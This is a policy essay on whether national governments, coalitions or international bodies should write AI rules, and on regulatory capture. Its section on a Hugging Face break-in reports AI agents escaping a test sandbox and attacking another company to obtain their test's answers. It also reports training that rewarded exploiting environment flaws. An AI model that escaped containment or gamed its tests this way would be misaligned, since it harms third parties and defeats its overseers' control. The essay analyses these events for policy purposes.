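# Who should write AI rules: national governments, coalitions of states and international bodies, and how to prevent regulatory capture

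## What AI rules are, who writes them now, and what regulatory capture means

AI rules are the laws, promises and technical standards that govern how companies develop, test, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most are recent. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) traces the rush of policy-making to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, after which many national governments and most multilateral organisations took up the subject. Four years later, the European Union has a binding law and an office that enforces it, and China has binding regulations. The US federal government relies on a voluntary framework, and the first binding international treaty on AI still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect.

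People who agree that AI needs public rules often disagree about whether national governments, a group of like-minded states or a worldwide body should write them. AI companies take part in this argument too. In spring 2023, three co-founders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, and the UN Secretary-General backed the idea. Klein and Patrick (2024) recount this in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, but they expect a patchwork of overlapping institutions.

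### What the rules apply to

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The standard example is a large language model, which can draft a letter, write software and answer a medical question. A program that only reads chest X-rays is not general-purpose. Because thousands of products may use the same model, a fault in it can affect all of them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose the label when better ones appear.

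Lawmakers need something firmer than "most capable", and many have settled on training compute: the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Engineers often estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

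A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, and the EU uses two. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, EU law presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. The example model is just over this threshold. Its developer could still argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, here 4 × 10²⁴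 FLOP, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and a regulator can check it against hardware and records. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, which compute doesn't measure directly. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instead directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".

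The two definitions can easily cover different models. A fairly small model that is good at breaking into computers could meet the American definition but fall below the EU threshold, and the reverse could be true of a very large model that is poor at hacking. The American test is more closely tied to the harm that worries officials, but it covers only one kind of harm, and a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

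### Commitments, standards, laws and treaties

A voluntary commitment binds only the company that makes it. In July 2023, for instance, seven leading AI companies agreed with the Biden administration on safeguards, including security testing. A company that drops such a promise can expect bad press and awkward questions from officials, but it pays no fine unless its conduct also breaks a law, such as a ban on deceiving customers.

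Technical standards describe how to do a task, such as testing a model or keeping records of its risks. Specialist bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish them, and company engineers do much of the drafting. Standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them, and any penalty for ignoring them comes from that contract or law. Kerry and colleagues treat standards as a key part of AI governance and argue that the legitimacy of standards depends on including more governments and civil society groups in the process, especially from poorer countries.

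National law binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it. EU regulations do the same across the member states. When the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, suspects a breach, it can request documents, obtain access to the model and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

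Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The newsletter also summarises an open letter from civil society groups and researchers who complain that the most demanding EU duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. If they are right, even binding rules can depend heavily on companies' own accounts.

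Laws written without general-purpose models in mind can also apply to them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, over sexualised images linked to its Grok tool.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and it usually affects companies only through the laws those states pass. A state that breaks a treaty answers to the other parties, typically through diplomacy. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted an AI convention in May 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification,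 by the EU in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so four more parties must ratify, including at least three Council of Europe members.

Even once in force, the convention will affect companies unevenly. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova links how the convention covers public authorities and private actors to its origin as a Council of Europe treaty. Parties have some choice in how they cover private actors. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

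These categories overlap in practice. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that stays out must persuade the Commission that it meets its legal duties some other way. The Commission's guidelines on the two compute thresholds are not legally binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer would be unwise to ignore them.

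In the United States, the federal framework is voluntary in law but may not be in practice. The June order invites developers to give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners, and it states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, adds that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* nevertheless calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and Axios' *AI+ Government* described federal policy in June 2026 as a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. These accounts are compatible, because even if no statute lets the government demand access, a company still has to consider the consequences of refusing.

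Congress could supply the missing statute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give the federal government that power and override state AI laws. The draft was still under negotiation in September 2026.

### Who sets rules in December 2026

| Rule-maker | Main instrument for general-purpose AI | Binding on developers? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
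| European Union | AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Yes | European Commission |
| US federal government | Voluntary framework under the June 2026 order | No | White House |
| US states | State AI laws, which a draft Senate bill would override | Yes, within each law's scope | Stan |
| China | Regulations on algorithms, synthetic content and generative AI | Yes | Klein and Patrick |
| Council of Europe | AI convention, one ratification of the five it needs | No; not yet in force | Dutch Treaty Database |
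| G7 (seven large industrial democracies) | Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | No | Klein and Patrick |
| United Nations | UNESCO ethics recommendation, 2021; scientific panel under a 2024 compact | No | Kerry and colleagues |
| Technical standards bodies | Published standards | Only through a law or contract | Kerry and colleagues |

Binding AI rules can otherwise have little in common. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. China's generative AI measures, in effect since August 2023, restrict chatbots from producing "fake and harmful information", which includes content about subverting state power. Klein and Patrick judged in 2024 that controlling information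 was the main motive behind the Chinese rules, and noted that officials had already relaxed some of them because they feared holding back industry.

None of the international bodies in the table can currently fine a developer or keep a model off the market. But in November 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU was pursuing global rules through the G7, the UN and the G20, a wider group of large economies.

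### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to show that a rule serves the public worse than it otherwise would have, and that the industry caused this. Showing that companies like the rule is not enough.

As an example of regulatory capture, suppose an agency plans to make AI developers pay for outside safety tests before each release. The largest developer lends the agency the staff who draft the rule and lets senior officials know that well-paid jobs await them. The final rule exempts any company with its own testing department, even though the agency's trials found that outside testers catch faults that in-house teams miss. Smaller rivals without one still have to pay.

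In ordinary lobbying, the same developer might ask for a meeting, which the agency records, and argue that the same rule's 90-day testing period is too long. Officials also hear from testing laboratories and consumer groups, then settle on 60 days and publish their reasons. The company gets part of what it wanted, but the officials weigh its request against other evidence and make the decision themselves.

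Honest expert advice can save a company money too. An engineer at the developer warns that the draft test counts correct refusals as failures, so a model that correctly refuses a request scores worse than one that complies. An independent laboratory repeats the test and finds the same flaw, and the agency corrects it. The developer avoids an unnecessary expense, and the public gets a better test.

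A regulator can fail without being captured. For example, officials might base a compute threshold on last year's models, and developers might then find ways to train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold. Companies would benefit from the mistake without having caused it. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better information and faster revision would fix the threshold, but they wouldn't fix a captured agency that already had the information and set it aside.

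Real cases are harder to classify. Trump planned to sign a broader version of the June 2026 order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The change reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). If the calls caused the change, industry figures helped narrow the order, which meets part of the definition of capture but is equally consistent with successful lobbying.

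It is still unclear whether the public lost anything. A person who thinks frontier models need compulsory review will say that it did. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, has argued against government vetting because a licensing regime could harden into a "competitive moat" around the established companies. On that view, the stricter system would serve the incumbents. Capture can therefore produce rules that are too weak or rules that are too burdensome for newcomers. A record of who telephoned whom cannot show which has happened without a separate judgment about what the rule should have achieved.

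Any proposal for AI rules therefore has to specify which authority can address the risk and who will control that authority. The EU can fine a foreign developer that sells there, but it has far less power over one that doesn't, and a treaty does little to constrain a developer whose government has not joined. Control of the authority matters because every developer has a reason to try to influence an agency that can stop a release.

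## Should governments write AI rules, and at which level?

The case for public rules on frontier AI rests on three claims: an AI accident can harm people who have no dealings with the developer, customers can't tell how safe a model is, and a developer that slows down to take precautions loses ground to competitors that don't. If these claims hold, commercial pressure alone will produce less safety than the public wants, and a law could correct this by requiring the same precautions of every developer. An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence on each claim.

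### The break-in at Hugging Face

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and placed the models in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that should have had no direct internet access. Around 9 July the AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) exploited an unknown software flaw and escaped. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test, and attacked it between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July.

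The agents could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached a customer of another company, Modal Labs. Hugging Face had no part in the test, yet it had to contain and investigate the attack. So the claim about harm to third parties holds here, although the damage was modest. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) compares the case with a hospital or power grid, where similar behaviour could have done much more harm.

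Existing law offers a remedy. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta wants court orders to change the company's conduct, the surrender of any related profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 violations by each, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The court orders could matter far more. But a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and damages can't fully compensate victims if an accident costs more than the company is worth. These limits are the main reason to want rules that apply before an accident.

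OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California's suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. These disclosures may help OpenAI in court, but they also support a rule for the whole industry.

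The evidence on what customers can know is more complicated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists unequal access to information among the main obstacles for policymakers. Xinhua reports that Bonta's complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. A careful customer could therefore have learned of about a third of them. However, the main driver of the break-in was a research model that OpenAI had not released, so no customer could have refused it, and a rule that applies only when a company puts a model on sale would not have covered it.

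The incident is weak evidence about the effects of competition. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment. A company with no competitors might have made the same mistakes. OpenAI later delayed its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices, so competition did not prevent all caution.

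Anthropic's own conduct is better evidence. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety commitments, originally included a promise to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement of the new policy that some stricter safeguards might be impossible without collective action. A company has an obvious interest in explaining a broken promise this way, but companies do have an incentive to avoid commitments that their competitors haven't made.

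Suppose two developers would each earn $10 billion from a new model. Extra testing costs a developer $1 billion, and one that tests alone also loses $4 billion in sales to the other. Every untested release leads to accidents that cost each company $2 billion.

| Profit in $ billion | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 9, B 9 | A 3, B 12 |
| A skips testing | A 12, B 3 | A 6, B 6 |

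Whatever B does, A earns more by skipping the tests, and the same is true for B. So both skip them and earn $6 billion each, whereas a rule requiring both to test would give them $9 billion each. But if a cautious developer lost less than $1 billion in sales, testing would pay for itself and competition would not be a reason for a rule. Harm to third parties could still be a reason, since the table doesn't include it.

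### The case for restraint

Even if markets produce too little safety, governments could make things worse, partly because regulators may know too little to write good rules. Anthropic concedes that the science of evaluating models often can't settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't confidently say the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in. If the developer can't tell how dangerous its model is, an agency with fewer engineers will struggle too.

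The best reply is that some rules produce the missing knowledge. Covino and colleagues note that no federal rule requires incidents involving internal models to be reported, and that what the public learns about the break-in depends on voluntary disclosure. Officials can require such reports without knowing in advance which models are dangerous. The reply is weaker for a power to block models, because officials would have to judge how dangerous a model is before blocking it.

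Early rules may also target the wrong risks and then be hard to change. After the break-in, many AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that safety advocates find these models especially worrying because users can sometimes remove their safeguards. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were not open-weight, and Hugging Face reported that restrictions on proprietary frontier models had hampered its defence. A rule that made powerful models harder to obtain could therefore have left Hugging Face worse off, even if it also kept those models from some attackers.

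Lawmakers can build revision into a law, for example with a yearly review of which models it covers. The review helps only if someone acts on it. It also gives the agency more discretion and developers less certainty about what the law will require next year.

Compliance also has fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is 2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and half of revenue for one that earns $20 million. Exempting developers below a revenue threshold solves most of this problem, but the rules would then not cover a small company that trained a dangerous model.

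The remaining objection is that governments can abuse the power to stop a model, for instance by punishing a company that criticises them. Defenders of regulation usually respond by proposing published criteria, equal treatment and a right of appeal to a court. The US government's conduct in 2026 provides some evidence about whether those protections work.

### Two proposals for what governments should do

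In its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), Anthropic recommends binding duties for any developer that trains models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and a $600 million research budget would be exempt, however powerful its model.

The duties concern four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Developers would test for each risk and publish the results, issue a risk report at least every six months, maintain a security programme and engage an independent evaluator. They would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a government agency.

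Anthropic also wants governments to be able to block or deter dangerous releases, and offers several options. In the option it describes most fully, an agency could seek remedies if a developer failed to complete the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked adequate access, or if the risk assessment or outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The remedies include fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court for each remedy, require it to treat equally capable models alike, and forbid it from acting on its own assessment of risk.

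Forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment protects developers from arbitrary officials. It also means that if the developer and its evaluator both miss a danger, the agency can't act on that danger even if its own staff see it.

Another weakness is that Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident may not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The definition includes stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury, but the break-in doesn't clearly fit any of these. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, but only outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could dispute whether the break-in met each condition. The power to block deployment might not have helped either, because OpenAI was still testing the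 main model involved. The six-monthly risk reports would help more, because they must cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the released ones.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the AI researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast society is transformed. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore favour a broad set of defences, and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected part. They also want serious reform of existing institutions, and criticise people who treat preserving the status quo as an end in itself.

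They differ from Anthropic mainly over how much safety governments can get by controlling a few developers. Perrigo reports that many people estimate open models are three to six months behind the most advanced closed ones. If so, blocking a dangerous closed model might give only a few months before others can download something similar. Those months could still help if software companies used them to fix the flaws the model can find. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, and the second half of its framework covers resilience, including screening orders for synthetic DNA and securing widely used software. Controls allow time for this work, which reduces the harm if the controls fail.

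### State laws and the dispute over preemption

In the United States, the states acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets a 15-day deadline for incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

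These differences let lawmakers compare results. If the 72-hour deadline produces rushed, useless reports, California will have a reason to keep its longer one. If the Illinois audits uncover problems that published frameworks miss, other states can require audits too. So far the differences mostly add work for developers without creating conflicting duties. A developer can meet both deadlines, for example, by reporting within 72 hours. The laws would conflict if one state required a company to publish test results that another ordered it to keep secret.

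A weakness of all three laws is their high threshold for reporting incidents. Booth reports that the California and New York laws require disclosure only if an incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Covino and colleagues think the Hugging Face break-in probably falls below the thresholds in all three states. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says the version the legislature originally passed would have covered the break-in. When Bonta sued OpenAI, he relied on much older and more general kinds of law.

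Congress can override state law, a power called preemption, and the draft Senate bill on unsafe models would preempt state AI laws. Supporters of preemption can argue that one national standard is cheaper to follow than fifty, and that a few large states shouldn't set policy for the whole country. The federal government also has classified intelligence about cyberattacks and weapons that state agencies lack.

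The risk is that Congress replaces the state laws with something weaker. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own framework. Even then, it would limit preemption to state rules on the same narrow functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk. States would keep their powers over child safety and consumer protection, and people could still sue under general state law.

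At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives dangerous medical advice, Boone reports. None of those harms is among Anthropic's four risks. A broad preemption law could endanger these cases and Bonta's, but a narrow one would not. The argument for a single national standard is strongest for testing frontier models, because developers would otherwise have to repeat expensive work for several states. It is much weaker for ordinary consumer harm, which state courts have long handled.

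### Federal power without published criteria

National governments can do things that US states can't, such as controlling exports and using classified evidence. In June 2026 the Trump administration used both persuasive and compulsory powers over frontier models. The executive order of 2 June set up the voluntary framework for early government access. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that on 5 June the administration issued a national security memorandum under which, among other things, no company should be able to disable an AI system on which the US military depends.

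On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers in response. The company said the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but called the flaw narrow and argued that models already on the market posed the same risk. The Wall Street Journal reported that concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had prompted the order.

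Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI initially limited the release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, describes both episodes. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

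One argument for acting this way is that waiting for a formal rule could be reckless if officials have good reason to think a model can help attackers break into critical systems. Published criteria might also show attackers which weaknesses the government considers most serious. The June order was also temporary, so a mistake was easier to reverse than it would have been under a permanent ban.

But without criteria it is very hard to tell whether the government acted well. An agency with a published standard for all models could test Anthropic's claim that competing models had the same flaw. Without such a standard, the public can't tell whether the models came back because Anthropic fixed a serious problem or because the problem was never serious, and a developer that wants to comply can't find out what it should do before its next release. Jassy, who reportedly played a part in the affair,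 may have given the government a useful warning. But when executives of large companies can prompt action against another company's product, officials need a way to show that they have checked the executives' claims.

The order applied to foreign nationals because it relied on export controls, which govern foreign access, even though an American could use the same method to bypass the safeguards. Allied governments that used Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems also lost access. A statute written for dangerous models could have let officials target the flaw in the safeguards.

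The review of releases also did not stop GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models the government had been concerned with before release, from taking part in the Hugging Face break-in weeks later, alongside the unreleased research model. Covino and colleagues recommend clarifying that the voluntary framework applies as soon as a company starts using a model internally. Officials would then see models earlier, but still only with the developer's agreement.

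### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In a separate dispute over how the government may use AI it buys, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a threat to the security of its systems.

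Two courts have since reached different results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

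The government has a strong argument, because an army can't safely depend on software that its supplier might alter or restrict during an operation, and a buyer is entitled to choose another supplier. Anthropic argues that the government punished it for expressing a view about how others should use its product. Officials may have had a legitimate security concern and also wanted to retaliate. Cancelling the contract would have addressed much of the security concern. A public designation goes further, because it can lead other companies that work with the military to avoid the supplier too.

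The episode supports using courts as a check on government, though a slow and uncertain one. One court found a violation of the Constitution, while another deferred to the government on a closely related measure. A developer with less money than Anthropic might have given in long before either ruling. The episode is also a reason to keep the power to approve models away from departments that buy them, since a department negotiating a contract could otherwise threaten to delay a supplier's next release.

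### Risks that cross borders

National law works best when the developer, its computers and the people it might harm are in the same country. The United States can inspect OpenAI's laboratories and compel its staff to answer questions. It has much less power over a developer abroad that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, and foreign governments have the same problem with American companies. National decisions can also affect people abroad who have no say in them, as when Washington's June order cut off users in allied countries. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a country that relies on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

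International rules could set common reporting duties, let governments warn each other about dangerous models and limit sudden losses of access. They would do little good without national agencies to carry them out, because a developer's host state usually has the evidence and the power to compel the developer. An international body would therefore need states to share information and accept limits on powers they now use alone.

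## What a worldwide body could do, and why states have not given one power

A worldwide body could do four jobs for AI: assess the science, set standards, inspect developers and restrict dangerous systems. States would give up far more control by letting an outside authority close a laboratory than by letting experts write a report. So far they have agreed only to the report and a forum to discuss it. People who want a stronger body often point to older institutions. In September 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as cases where states had agreed on rules for a dangerous technology (UN News, 2025). Those institutions draw their authority from very different sources, not all of which are available for AI.

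### Assessing the science

The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. It has scientists review published studies rather than do new research, and governments then approve the summary line by line. The IPCC can't require anyone to cut emissions, but a government that has approved a sentence about warming can't easily dispute it later in treaty talks.

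This procedure is slow. The IPCC's sixth round of reports ran from 2015 to 2023, and a frontier model released at the start of a round that long would be obsolete well before it ended. Climate scientists also work mostly from public data, whereas AI companies hold much of the best evidence about their own models.

The UN's version for AI is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report, from July 2026, in which the panel warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. But the co-chairs declined to recommend any policies, because they thought that would politicise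 the panel's work.

The panel is much faster than the IPCC. It reports every year and publishes shorter briefs in between. In September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, it described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the panel depends on what companies choose to disclose, and its mandate lasts only three years.

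Governments discussed the panel's report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 UN member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The United States sent a working-level official, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Some participants in a later expert discussion saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI governance, while others found it abstract. States have agreed to only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Participants can exchange views in two days a year, but they can't write detailed technical standards in that time.

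### Setting standards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for aircraft under a treaty signed in Chicago in 1944. A council of elected member states adopts the standards by a two-thirds vote. Each standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object, so one reluctant government can't block it for everyone. A state that can't comply must notify ICAO of how its own practice differs.

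National authorities, not ICAO, license pilots and certify aircraft. Other states must recognise a country's certificates if they meet ICAO's minimum standards, but can refuse to let its aircraft in if they don't. An airline that wants to fly abroad therefore has a strong reason to want its own government to comply.

This pressure would be weaker for AI, because a company can offer a model over the internet without any physical presence in the country, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Aviation standards also draw on decades of crash investigations whose findings regulators shared. AI developers have no comparable record and often can't agree on what a test result means, but states could start investigating AI accidents and sharing the findings before they agree on any safety limit.

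### Inspecting developers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the model that OpenAI's co-founders had in mind in 2023. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites, compare operators' records with the material they find, and investigate discrepancies. One of their yardsticks is 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb. The agency can't punish a violator, but its board can report one to the UN Security Council.

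Much of the IAEA's authority comes from a bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they were to get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the states with nuclear weapons promised to negotiate on disarmament. The treaty didn't require the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, to accept inspections.

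An AI inspectorate would have to cover the United States and China, which the nuclear treaty exempted from inspection. Inspectors would be most useful in these two countries because they have most of the computing power. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent.

Inspecting AI also differs from inspecting nuclear material, because making plutonium takes large plants and leaves physical traces, while a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Most inspection proposals focus on AI chips because they are easier to count than files. Inspectors can miss a great deal even with physical material. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting the sites it had declared. States responded in 1997 with a protocol that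 gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

### Restricting dangerous systems

No international body has a general power to stop a dangerous technology wherever it appears. The United States proposed such a body for nuclear energy in 1946, in the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have owned or managed every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, and no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the plan failed. Rivals would be just as suspicious of a country that led in AI and offered to stop only after they had stopped.

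The UN Security Council is the nearest existing equivalent to such a body. It can impose binding duties on all UN members when it finds a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. It could therefore act against a developer in a small country, but not against an American or Chinese developer if that developer's government objected.

Some campaigners have therefore asked for a short list of prohibitions and left the choice of institution open. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Bengio, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Ressa announced at the UN. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain uses and behaviours of AI, with robust enforcement. Their examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human control. Governments have not reached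 such an agreement, with less than four weeks left before the deadline.

The deadline was always ambitious, since negotiators spent more than a decade on the treaty banning chemical weapons. Even after states agreed on a short list, much of the hard work would remain. To enforce a ban on self-copying systems, for example, they would need a test for that ability and a way to find out who had built such a system.

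The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, has tried to fill in those details. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor smaller runs above 10²² FLOP. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is ten times the ban's threshold, so the treaty would prohibit some new models that EU law doesn't presume to be especially risky. It would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, and require states to monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips from 2022.

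A rough calculation helps explain the figure of 16. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training:

16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At that rate a cluster would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so an unmonitored owner couldn't break the limit quickly. A hundred owners who pooled their chips could in theory reach it in 18 days, although slow connections between them would make it take much longer.

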